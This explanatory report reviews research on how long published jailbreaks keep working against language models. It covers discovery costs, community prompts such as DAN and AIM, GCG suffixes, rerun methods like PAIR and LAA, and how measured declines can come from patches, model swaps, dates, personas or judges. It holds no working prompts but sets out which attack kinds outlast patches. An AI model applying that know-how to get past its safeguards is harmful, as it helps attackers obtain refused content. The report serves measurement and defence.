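# How Long Published Jailbreaks Keep Working, and What Patching Does to an Attacker's Return

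## What is a reusable jailbreak, and when has it expired?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to answer a request that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the input is usually text. People have swapped jailbreaks on websites and forums since at least early 2023, and researchers publish new ones in papers. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, while others work with nearly any request a user attaches to them. Many people can reuse a jailbreak of the second kind until the developer changes something, and much of its value depends on how long that takes.

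### Refusals, classifiers and ways around them

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which leaves it able to write about almost anything, including harmful subjects. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on smaller, chosen material to shape how it behaves. In a common technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for malware or for help with a chemical weapon.

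Refusal training gives a model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the tendency has gaps. Wei and colleagues, as cited in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), explain that refusal training conflicts with the model's other training, which rewards following instructions, and that it covers a narrower range than the model's general abilities. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual format that it rarely saw during refusal training.

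Many providers add a second layer, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. Anthropic runs such classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model to catch dangerous cybersecurity uses. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a frontier language model takes so much time and money that its refusal training often runs months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas a provider can retrain a separate classifier far more often. They retrained their own classifier every week.

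A patch is any change the provider makes to its filters, classifiers or the model itself that lowers a known jailbreak's success. Patch cadence is how often the provider deploys patches. Response lag is the time between the provider learning of a particular jailbreak and deploying a patch for it. A provider that patches often can still have a long response lag. For example, it may deploy patches every week but need two months to patch a jailbreak it does not know how to stop.

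Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreak research, describes the procedure formally. The attacker transforms a harmful request P into a jailbreak prompt T(P), the model responds, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the response fulfils P. The judge is not shown T(P), because the transformation may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

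### The part that can be used again

Piet and colleagues divide a malicious prompt into a payload, which is the harmful request, and an exploit, which is the wording around it that gets past the model's refusals. Many prompts on JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024, had a marked blank for the payload, so the exploit stayed the same whatever the request. An exploit that works with many different payloads is a universal jailbreak. Definitions of "many" vary. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of five fields of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

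The exploit can be a string that doesn't read like a sentence, such as an adversarial suffix, which is found by automated search and makes a model more likely to comply when added to a request. It can also be an image or an audio clip. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes ones optimised to have the same effect on models that accept them. Some exploits work across models as well as across requests. Zhou and colleagues cite the original evaluation of GCG, an automated search that ran on openly downloadable models. The suffixes it found also worked on OpenAI's closed models, with an attack success rate of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4.

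Because the exploit and the payload come apart, the attacker pays for the exploit once. This makes the attack amortised, in the accountant's sense: its one-off cost spreads over many later uses. Let F be the discovery cost (what it takes to find a new jailbreak), c the cost of sending one request, and n the number of uses. The average cost per use is then

F/n + c.

Timm and colleagues provide a realistic value for F. They combined known techniques at random and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro this way costs about $278. If each request then costs one cent to send, an attacker who uses the jailbreak once pays $278.01. The average cost per use falls to $2.79 over 100 uses and to just under four cents over 10,000. Even if one attempt in four fails, each answered request at 10,000 uses costs only about five cents. An attacker who had to find a new single-purpose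 jailbreak at the same price for each of 10,000 requests would spend $2.78 million.

The $278 figure applies to people who already have the toolkit, and it varies widely by target. It was $58 for Grok 4.5. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group could only estimate a lower bound on F for those models. The example also takes n as given, but a patch can limit n. If the provider blocks the jailbreak after its hundredth use, the attacker's average cost stays at $2.79 per use. To use the jailbreak again, the attacker must pay a repair cost, which is the cost of making an expired jailbreak work again.

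### String, template, technique, method

When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the fix may have affected any of four things, which can expire at different times.

The narrowest kind of reusable jailbreak is an exact string that attackers copy and paste. This includes adversarial suffixes and any prompt that circulates word for word on a forum. A provider can stop an exact string with a filter that recognises it. Timm and colleagues assumed that verbatim public prompts work less well because providers patch the widely shared ones, so they built their test from mechanisms found in public sources instead of finished prompts. They did not set out to measure this effect.

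A template is a prompt with a slot for the request, plus every variant that rewording or reformatting it can produce. Blocking one variant may leave the others working. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid combinations from a set of 67 building blocks. They also asked one experienced attacker to specify 500 variants by hand, and 385 of those were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, so losing any one of them would hardly matter to an attacker.

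A technique is the idea that makes a template work. *Explained*, a newspaper primer by Kumari, lists several, including asking the model to play a character not bound by the usual restrictions, hiding the intent behind odd spellings or translations, and starting with harmless questions and escalating over several turns. To stop a technique, the provider has to get the model or its classifier to recognise the idea in wordings that nobody has written yet. A technique can also stop working on one system and still work on another. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised the ASR across models and fields of harm, while others raised it in some settings but had little effect or even lowered it in others. Xu and colleagues note that most published attacks still rely on human-designed strategies, which tend to produce prompts that repeat the same patterns and are therefore easier to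 detect. If a technique has only a few workable phrasings, blocking the known prompts may come close to blocking the technique.

The last of the four is an automated method that produces new attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns published attacks into runnable code for testing, separates the search strategy, which generates and selects candidate prompts, from the carrier strategy, which packages the harmful request. GCG is a search strategy, and the suffixes are its output. If a patch stops a suffix, the attacker can pay to run the search again. Timm and colleagues left such methods out of their test because each needs a long search against the live target, which is too expensive to repeat across thousands of combinations. A method stops working on a system when the search no longer finds anything at an affordable price, or when the system withholds the feedback the search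 depends on. Several methods in Xu and colleagues' review rely on the probabilities a model reports for each word it might produce. According to Zhou and colleagues, providers have already restricted access to those probabilities, after researchers used them to extract parts of the models.

In typical cases, strings will probably stop working first and methods last, since each level can be used to regenerate the one below it. But a method that depends on a single feature of the interface can fail the day a provider removes that feature, and a pasted prompt may keep working for years on a system that nobody updates.

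### Shelf life

A jailbreak's shelf life is the time from its publication until its attack success rate (ASR) on a given deployed system falls below a stated threshold. A claim that a jailbreak "still works" is nearly meaningless without a named system, a threshold and a date.

To say that a jailbreak has expired on a system, one has to specify the model version, the filters around it and the settings. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, in the week of 13 July. Ten of the hand-built variants were universal for biological weapons on the older model and none were on the newer one, but in the other four fields the newer model was at least as exposed as the older one. Whether those jailbreaks had expired therefore depends on the model version and the kind of request. Models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer are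 generally harder to jailbreak, so the same prompt can work at one reasoning setting and fail at another.

Whether a jailbreak has expired depends on the chosen threshold. If its ASR falls from 80% to 70%, it has expired under a 75% threshold but not under a 10% one. The result also depends on the judge. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 attempts, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those average error rates, a jailbreak that human raters would score at 90% comes out at about 69%, below the group's own threshold. Two teams with different judges could therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak had expired even if the system had not changed.

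A jailbreak's shelf life starts at publication, although somebody may have used it privately before then. The end date is harder to determine because researchers test at intervals. If a prompt works on 1 March and fails on 1 June, its shelf life is uncertain by three months. If it still works at the last test, researchers know only its minimum shelf life.

### Names that outlast the model behind them

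A system's name doesn't always identify one fixed version of a model, because providers offer both snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version that the provider keeps available. An alias is a name that the provider points at one snapshot today and at a newer one later. A program that sends requests to an alias keeps using the same name after the switch, so nothing in its requests shows that the model has changed.

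Vendors sometimes disclose when they change the model behind a name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new versions behind the name `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a researcher who tested a jailbreak on that name in mid-May and again in mid-August would have tested different versions, three switches apart. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. Under an earlier policy described in its *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release. A user complained in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* that the company had repointed its audio models by stealth, though this is only one person's account.

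Testing on a snapshot only partly avoids the problem. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) behind an existing model ID, and since its 4.6 generation even IDs without a date are fixed snapshots. But the safety classifiers, the request router and other systems around the model can change under the same ID. A provider can therefore patch a jailbreak without changing the snapshot, and an outsider would see only that the ASR had dropped. Zhou and colleagues note that customers of a closed model have little to check against. They can compare its outputs with samples they collected earlier, which may reveal that something has changed.

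A jailbreak against a particular model snapshot can last only until that snapshot is shut down, even if nobody ever patches it. OpenAI, for example, told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove three image models on 1 December (*Deprecations*).

### Working, but worth nothing

A jailbreak is obsolete when it still works but gives the attacker nothing that freely available tools do not. This can happen even if its attack success rate (ASR) has not changed.

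The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, uses a similar idea in a draft scheme for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scheme scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, and that this score limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. A jailbreak scores zero if existing models or tools can already do as much, including tools that attackers have to buy. For example, a jailbreak that yields an ordinary attack for flooding a website with traffic scores zero because black-market services already sell such attacks. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but ordinary security practice should deal with it. The baseline moves as models improve, so a jailbreak rated in 2026 could score lower in 2028 even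 if the prompt and the model it targets stay the same. The scheme is a first version, open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

A provider's patches make a jailbreak expire, while other developers' releases make it obsolete. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker blocked by one model's safeguards can look for another model that will help. If a weakly guarded model does a task equally well, an attacker can use a $58 jailbreak on it instead of a far more expensive one on a well-guarded model. The expensive jailbreak keeps its value only for tasks that no easier-to-jailbreak model can do yet, and each new release from a competitor may reduce the number of those tasks.

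## How long have published prompts and suffixes kept working?

Jailbreaks that users posted online in the first months of 2023 kept working against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for roughly eight months to a year. Most of them stopped working at once when OpenAI moved to a new version of the model. On a GPT-4 snapshot that OpenAI kept in service, at least one of the same prompts still worked more than seventeen months after its family first appeared. Researchers who generated new prompts for each version, instead of replaying old ones, found much smaller declines in success rates.

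Most of the models behind these results date from 2023 and 2024, several generations before the systems that Timm and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026. The results are still useful because OpenAI kept dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 available at the same time, so researchers could run identical prompts on each.

### Community prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Much of this evidence depends on one collection of prompts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Many were near-copies of one another, so the group sorted them into 131 families by how many characters one would have to change to turn one text into another. Eleven families had nine or more members. The oldest of these descends from DAN ("do anything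 now"), which asks the model to play a character that ignores its rules.

The test used five prompts from each of the eleven large families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. Each of the 55 prompts was attached to 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and every question was asked five times. The test covered the GPT-3.5 snapshots of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023.

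The average ASR barely changed over three and a half months of development, from 68.5% on the March snapshot to 67.1% on the June one. On the November snapshot it was 10.3%. In March, 37 of the 55 prompts had an ASR above 80%. In November, 39 were below 10%, including the ones that had done best before, so an attacker who had settled on the strongest prompt of the summer would have lost nearly all of its effectiveness. The highest ASR of any prompt was 99.8% in March, 99.7% in June and 47.7% in November, and the November figure came from a different prompt from the earlier two.

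With no jailbreak attached, GPT-3.5 answered about the same share of questions each time, 41.0% in March, 41.3% in June and 41.6% in November. These rates are high because the policy also covered subjects such as political lobbying, where the March snapshot answered 96.7% of plain questions, compared with 5.3% for illegal activity. By November, adding an old jailbreak to a question cut the chance of an answer by about three quarters. When Shen and colleagues replaced the forbidden question in the failed prompts with a harmless sum, one plus one, the November snapshot still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak wording itself.

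Their design measures the difference between versions well, but it is less informative about how a prompt ages. Because the group always included the latest member of each family, and five of the eleven families were still gaining members after 6 November, at least five of the 55 prompts were newer than the snapshot that was supposed to come after them. One family first appeared in August, so all of its prompts were newer than the June snapshot.

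Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts sampled from the smaller families. These had an average ASR of 64.4% in March, 61.4% in June and 16.2% in November, so being less common protected them only a little. Three of them, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, still had an ASR above 80% on the November snapshot, where no prompt from the large families reached 50%. Three survivors in 129 is thin evidence that a provider finds the popular prompts first and misses the rare ones. If prompts from the large families had survived at the same rate, about 1.3 of the 55 would be expected to survive, and there would be no survivors about a quarter of the time.

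### The same snapshots, scored another way

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested the same three snapshots with the same 390 questions and found a slower decline. Each question was paired with 24 of the community prompts that Shen's group had collected, and an attack counted as a success if any of the 24 produced an answer. The ASR was 77.2% on the March snapshot, 66.1% on the June snapshot and 51.3% on the November snapshot.

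Most of the gap between 51.3% and Shen's 10.3% comes from the counting rule. Shen's figure is an attacker's success rate with one prompt picked at random, and Takemoto's is the success rate when the attacker tries the prompts in a collection until one works. If each of Takemoto's 24 prompts had worked on 10.3% of questions, independently of the others, at least one would have worked on about 93% of questions. The actual figure was 51.3%, so the prompts must have succeeded and failed largely on the same questions.

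On the November snapshot, the 24 prompts got answers to every question about legal opinions and political lobbying, and to 96.7% of those asking for financial advice. The model answered most of these without a jailbreak. Together, the prompts got answers to 6.7% of the questions about fraud, and to 10.0% each for illegal activity and physical harm. The overall figure of 51.3% therefore overstates how useful the old prompts still were for the requests that worry people most.

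Takemoto's attack success rate had already fallen by 11 points in June 2023, more than chance would produce with 390 questions, while Shen's had barely moved. For questions with no jailbreak attached, Takemoto's rate on the November snapshot was lower than Shen's, at 34.4% against 41.6%. It ought to have been higher, because Takemoto asked each question 25 times and counted a success if any attempt got an answer, while Shen took an average. The judges or the settings must have differed, so the fall within each study is more trustworthy than any comparison of levels between them.

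Takemoto also ran an automated method that wrote new prompts against whichever snapshot was under test. Its ASR stayed above 80% on all three snapshots, including 81.0% on the November one. It also kept working on the serious subjects, with an ASR of 66.7% for fraud and 60.0% for illegal activity. OpenAI's changes had made a particular set of prompts nearly useless without making the model much harder to jailbreak with new ones.

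A second set of 50 requests gives clearer results because it leaves out the advice questions and contains only requests for harmful behaviour. The old community prompts succeeded on 8.0% of these requests with GPT-3.5 and 2.0% with GPT-4, both in their November versions, and on 58.0% with Google's Gemini Pro. New prompts from the automated method succeeded on 80.0%, 88.0% and 72.0%, respectively. Takemoto had no earlier Gemini version to compare, and most of the old prompts had been written for GPT-3.5, so the 58.0% doesn't show that they aged slowly. But prompts that had almost stopped working on OpenAI's models still worked more than half the time on Google's.

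### Time online and time working

The abstract of *Do Anything Now* reports that the earliest of five highly effective prompts had "persisted online for over 240 days". This figure measures how long people kept sharing the prompt, so it doesn't show how long the prompt kept working.

The time a family of jailbreaks circulates can understate or overstate how long its prompts work. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and people shared them for only 42 days on average. The 129 sampled prompts came from these families, and 50 of the 129 still had an ASR above 80% on the March snapshot. People had lost interest in those 50 while they still worked. The large families lasted 208 days on average, partly because people kept editing them. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had revised and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord account that had produced 36 over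 250 days. Prompt length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT, which fits the idea that users lengthened their prompts as the old ones weakened. A family that stays online for nine months may therefore contain no prompt that worked the whole time.

The date of publication is also hard to pin down. People on a Discord server shared one family of prompts, called "Anarchy", for 109 days before it reached the prompt websites and 142 days before it reached Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. Counting from its arrival on Reddit would understate how long such a prompt worked by more than four months.

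Repeated tests of the same prompt on the same service give a better estimate of how long it keeps working. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a series. Its human-written prompts were the three with the most votes on JailbreakChat. One of these, AIM, succeeded on 99% of the study's 160 questions with GPT-3.5 and 62% with GPT-4, compared with 44% and 38% for plain questions. The group repeated the attacks every two weeks for about seven months, from January to August 2024, using OpenAI's general model names rather than dated snapshots.

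On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the general GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. Every attack in the series except one then became less effective, and the human-written prompts were no longer much use. Shen's group first saw the family of prompts named after AIM on 11 March 2023. If AIM dates from then, it worked on the default GPT-3.5 for about eleven months. By 6 November 2023, OpenAI had a snapshot that refused most community prompts, but customers who used the general name did not get that protection for another 102 days.

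Nothing comparable happened on GPT-4. The model name pointed to the June 2023 snapshot for the whole period, and Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines, in one of the other two human-written prompts and in an attack that encodes the request. AIM still worked at the last test, when it was more than seventeen months old, and the series doesn't show how much longer it lasted. Takemoto had found that 24 community prompts together succeeded on only 2.0% of harmful requests on the November 2023 preview of GPT-4, which OpenAI sold at the same time as the June snapshot.

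In both GPT series, the ASR stayed roughly level within each version and dropped when the version changed. The three snapshots that Shen tested fit the same pattern: the prompts lost none of their effectiveness between the first two and nearly all of it at the third. A half-life would be the wrong summary for these data because the prompts did not lose effectiveness gradually, as they might have if each new user had given the provider another chance to notice them. AIM worked until OpenAI replaced the model served under the same name with one that recognised it, which might have happened after three months or after twenty.

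### Running the method again

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight models. Most were automated methods that built a new prompt for each question and model, but the three human-written prompts were used unchanged. The study therefore compares fixed prompts with methods that are rerun each time, using the same judge for both, which agreed with human labels on 95% of 640 sampled answers. It also includes small models from three successive Meta generations, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, released within about a year.

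The fixed prompts worked poorly on Llama 2 and not at all on the two later models. AIM succeeded on 13% of questions with Llama 2 and 0% with both later models, which answered 39% of questions asked without a jailbreak. As with the November version of GPT-3.5, an old jailbreak did worse than asking plainly. MasterKey, a method in which a language model rewrites existing human prompts, did almost as badly as AIM, succeeding on 11%, 7% and 5% of questions on the three models in turn, though it had reached 90% on GPT-3.5. The group suspected that the models rejected its rewrites because they resembled the originals too closely.

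Methods that composed prompts without relying on the old ones held up better. PAIR, which has one language model revise its attacks according to how the target responds, scored 48%, 46% and 41% on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 respectively. TAP, a more elaborate method of the same kind, scored 44%, 47% and 43%. The strongest attack in the study, LAA, combines a prompt template with a suffix found by random search, and it scored 88%, 88% and 55%.

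These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods kept working. Llama 2 answered 31% of the plain questions and both successors answered 39%, so an attack that kept the same ASR was adding less to what the model would answer anyway. PAIR's margin over plain questions shrank from 17 percentage points to 2, and LAA's from 57 to 16. The averages over 16 subjects also mix mild requests with serious ones. Across all 17 attacks, the ASR for malicious software fell from 30% on Llama 2 to 19% on Llama 3.1, and for terrorist content from 16% to 9%. The methods became less effective on newer models, but more slowly than the fixed prompts did.

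A few attacks worked better on newer models. Translating requests into Zulu worked on 8% of questions with Llama 2, 14% with Llama 3 and 21% with Llama 3.1, and a combination of encoding and formatting tricks rose from 6% to 21%. Both remained less effective than asking plainly, but on GPT-4, a far more capable model, they worked on 76% and 74% of questions. Chu and colleagues attribute this to ability, since a model must understand a disguised request before it can answer it, and better models understand more disguises. An attack that fails on one generation may therefore work on a later, more capable one.

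The tests run on GPT-3.5 every two weeks agree with the Llama results. When OpenAI switched the version in February 2024, PAIR was the only attack that did not become less effective. TAP and GPTFuzz, a method that mutates human-written templates, were relatively stable. The human-written prompts and most of the disguises became much less effective that same day.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested more generations of models and found that upgrades did not reliably make them more robust. They ran the jailbreak methods PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz against successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 1 to 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 3. They also tested whether small changes to a text make a model classify it wrongly, and whether a model picks a made-up answer over a correct one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall, but the Llama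 3 models did much worse across the tasks, and larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the snapshots before and after it but did worse on the other two tests.

That last result fits what Shen and Takemoto found on the same snapshot, and suggests that OpenAI had fixed a particular problem without making the model more robust in general. Liu's finding on Llama 3 is harder to reconcile with Chu's table, where Llama 3 was on average slightly more resistant than Llama 2. Part of the explanation for the difference is that Liu's three methods are among those whose success rates also changed little between the two generations in Chu's test (GPTFuzz fell from 41% to 31%, and PAIR and TAP changed by three points or less). Liu's group also judged Llama 3 on all three weaknesses together and included larger models.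 Their weekly tests for silent changes, which began in early 2024, used only the misclassification task, so they don't show how long a jailbreak keeps working.

### Adversarial suffixes since 2023

The suffixes that GCG found on open models in 2023 also worked on closed ones, so an attacker could run the compute-intensive search on their own hardware and use the result on a commercial service.

Chu's group reran the GCG search on the open model Vicuna and tried the resulting strings on other models. The strings succeeded on 87% of questions on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5 they succeeded on 44%, the same rate as plain questions, and on GPT-4 on 36%, slightly below the plain rate. The transferred strings beat plain questions on only two models, Llama 2 (33% against 31%) and the Chinese open model ChatGLM3 (by one point). On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 they succeeded on 27% and 29%, well below the 39% for plain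 questions.

The 44% isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, because the group asked different questions and generated new suffixes, one for each question, on a single model with a limited search. The suffixes published in 2023 might have done better or worse. But the retest shows that a routine run of GCG no longer gave an attacker anything that carried over to OpenAI's models.

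Running GCG directly on each Llama model, with full access to its weights, still produced working suffixes, with success rates of 56% on Llama 2, 51% on Llama 3 and 48% on Llama 3.1. The method therefore still worked for people who could download the target model, but its advantage over asking the questions without a suffix fell from 25 percentage points to 9.

Other kinds of prompt transferred better between models. LAA's prompts, also generated on Vicuna, succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 71% with GPT-4. TAP and AutoDAN, a method that evolves prompts from human-written ones, averaged a little over 50% on the seven other models, against 39% for plain questions. Of the nine methods that Chu and colleagues transferred from Vicuna, five produced prompts that did worse on average than plain questions. They think prompts transfer mostly through their meaning, while a suffix depends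 on the exact sequence of word fragments and on how one model processes them. If so, a bare suffix should also be the first to stop working when a provider retrains or replaces a model, even if the provider has never heard of it.

Takemoto expected suffixes to be easy to block, for two reasons. Only a limited number of them transfer to closed models, so a provider could list them. They also usually look like gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring how improbable the text is as language. Chu's group tried such a filter and found it effective against GCG. With that filter and seven other defences switched on together, GCG's ASR fell from 57% to 2%, while PAIR and TAP still reached 17% and 19%. So providers had a simple way to block this whole class of strings. The ASR figures alone don't show whether OpenAI used it or whether the later models just didn't respond to the strings.

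### Strings, templates and methods compared

The table below shows the main comparisons. "Replayed" means the researchers used the same text on both systems, and "rerun" means they let the method write new text for each. The second-to-last column gives the ASR of plain questions on the later system, and an attack with a lower ASR than that is worthless.

| Attack | Systems compared | ASR before | ASR after | Plain questions, after | Source |
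|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 prompts from large families, replayed (average) | GPT-3.5, March to November 2023 | 68.5% | 10.3% | 41.6% | Shen and colleagues |
| Best prompt on each snapshot | GPT-3.5, March to November 2023 | 99.8% | 47.7% | 41.6% | Shen and colleagues |
| 129 prompts from small families, replayed (average) | GPT-3.5, March to November 2023 | 64.4% | 16.2% | 41.6% | Shen and colleagues |
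| Any of 24 community prompts, replayed | GPT-3.5, March to November 2023 | 77.2% | 51.3% | 34.4% | Takemoto |
| Automated rewriting, rerun | GPT-3.5, March to November 2023 | over 80% | 81.0% | 34.4% | Takemoto |
| AIM, replayed | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, about a year | 13% | 0% | 39% | Chu and colleagues |
| PAIR, rerun | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, about a year | 48% | 41% | 39% | Chu and colleagues |
| LAA, rerun | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, about a year | 88% | 55% | 39% | Chu and colleagues |
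| GCG, rerun | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, about a year | 56% | 48% | 39% | Chu and colleagues |
| Requests in Zulu | Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, about a year | 8% | 21% | 39% | Chu and colleagues |

The attack success rate (ASR) of fixed text declined fastest. Every replayed set lost at least a third of its ASR within a year. Among the rerun methods, only LAA lost that much, and Takemoto's method lost none.

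It is harder to say whether an exact string expires sooner than the template behind it, because none of these studies tracked the two separately. Users had already turned each successful prompt into dozens of variants, and Shen's five samples per family mix originals with variants. Most of these samples failed together on the November snapshot, which suggests that whole templates stopped working. But the same group found that light rewording restored much of their effect, so the safeguard had probably blocked little beyond the familiar wording. Bare suffixes are the clearest case of a string that depends on one model. The published suffixes stopped transferring to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the search method still found new ones for any model an attacker could download.

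Timm and colleagues' comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 doesn't fit neatly with the idea that prompts expire steadily. In 2023, OpenAI's new snapshot disabled most community prompts whatever question was attached to them, even one plus one. In 2026, xAI's new version seems to have blocked jailbreaks for biological weapons but not for the other four fields of harm, so the same prompt could fail for one buyer and still work for another.

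## How much of a measured decline comes from patches?

A jailbreak that once worked can fail on a retest even if the provider has done nothing to stop it. In one experiment on a small open model, changing only the date in the model's instructions turned between 15% and 32% of recorded successes into failures. An effect of that size can't explain why most of the community prompts stopped working on GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot, but it could explain many smaller declines.

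### The same prompt on a different date

Software that runs a chat model usually puts a system prompt, a block of instructions that users don't normally see, before the user's message. Many open models come with a template that writes the current date into this block, so a researcher who reruns an unchanged test the next day sends the model slightly different text, usually without knowing it.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured how changing the date in the system prompt affects stored jailbreaks. They took 786 prompts that had worked against Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, when the system prompt carried the date 26 April 2026. They turned off random sampling and held the software and settings fixed. When they replayed the prompts with the original date, all 786 produced exactly the same answers as before. When they used eight other dates, picked at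 random from 2024 to 2026, between 67.9% and 84.9% of the prompts still worked, depending on the date.

Few of the prompts that failed had expired. Of the 786 prompts, 54.3% failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A researcher who retested only once, on a date when many prompts failed, would have concluded that nearly a third had expired.

The loss also depended on the attack method that produced the prompt. Prompts from ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another scenario, kept 81% to 93% of their successes across the plausible dates. Prompts with GCG suffixes kept 65% to 76%. Prompts from DeepInception, which uses layers of fiction, kept 58% to 93%, so they could have seemed durable or fragile depending on the day of the test. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 84% to 90% of the prompts that had worked on that model still worked after the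 date changed. Both models are small and come from one developer, so the size of the effect on large commercial systems is unknown. When a provider adds the date on its own servers, outsiders can't hold it constant or record it.

Other details of the set-up also affect the results. In a pilot with 32 stored successes, Zahran and colleagues found that having the model process four prompts at a time instead of one changed the verdict on nine of the 32.

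### Archives of successes

These losses look large partly because people who build jailbreak archives save the prompts that worked and discard the rest. A retest can therefore turn successes into failures but never the reverse.

The same group also ran six models on ordinary test questions that had not been selected for being answered correctly. Switching between two plausible dates changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. The overall score moved by only about 2.3 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out.

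Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 prompts, of which 200 always work, 400 work half the time and 400 never work. About 400 succeed on the first run, an attack success rate of 40%, and the researcher saves them. When the saved prompts are run again, the 200 that always work succeed, but only about half of the other 200 do. The success rate on the saved prompts seems to have fallen by a quarter, even though the model has not changed. Rerunning all 1,000 prompts would have given about 40% again.

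The remedy is to rerun the archive on the same system and use that score as the baseline. In the example, the baseline would be 75%, and only a fall below that would need explaining. Zahran and colleagues kept only successes that cleared the judge's threshold by a margin, leaving out 206 borderline ones. Including those would probably have made the loss larger.

The effect of selection on the earlier results depends on how each group chose its prompts. Shen and colleagues chose theirs mostly by their place in a family rather than by whether they worked, so selection should explain little of the November drop. The rate for plain questions barely changed between snapshots, so a change in the judge or the general settings is an unlikely cause.

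### Roles, random draws and judges

A system prompt can also give the model a role, as companies often do when they build a chat assistant. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN to create jailbreaks for seven open models with no role set. They then replayed the same jailbreaks with a system prompt that gave the model one of five personalities, such as agreeable or conscientious. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak. The largest rise in success rate was for LAA on Llama-2-7B, from 2% to 58%.

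For anyone replaying old jailbreaks, the drops in ASR matter more. In 12 of the 21 combinations, at least one personality lowered the ASR. AutoDAN's prompts dropped from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B when the model played an agreeable person, and LAA's dropped from 90% to 38% when it played an extravert. Each figure comes from 50 requests, so a single request changes it by two points, and these drops are far larger. An outsider who saw such a drop on a commercial service might well conclude that the provider had patched the jailbreak. The prompt could also stop working in one product and keep working in another built on the same model.

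Most commercial services choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one minute and an answer the next. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a prompt works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. If a researcher first allows 90 tries per request and later tries the prompt only once per request, the measured attack success rate will appear to fall from 60% to 1% even though the model hasn't changed. Two tests are comparable only if they allow the same number of tries.

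A change of judge can have a similar effect. Park and colleagues checked two judges, GPT-4 and one that looks for stock refusal phrases, against expert labels on 100 answers. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but GPT-4 wrongly counted 4.8% of the failures as successes, while the phrase-matching judge counted 53.2%. At those error rates, a jailbreak that truly works on half of all requests would score 70% with the phrase-matching judge and 46% with GPT-4. A researcher who switched to GPT-4 between two tests would report a 24-point decline.

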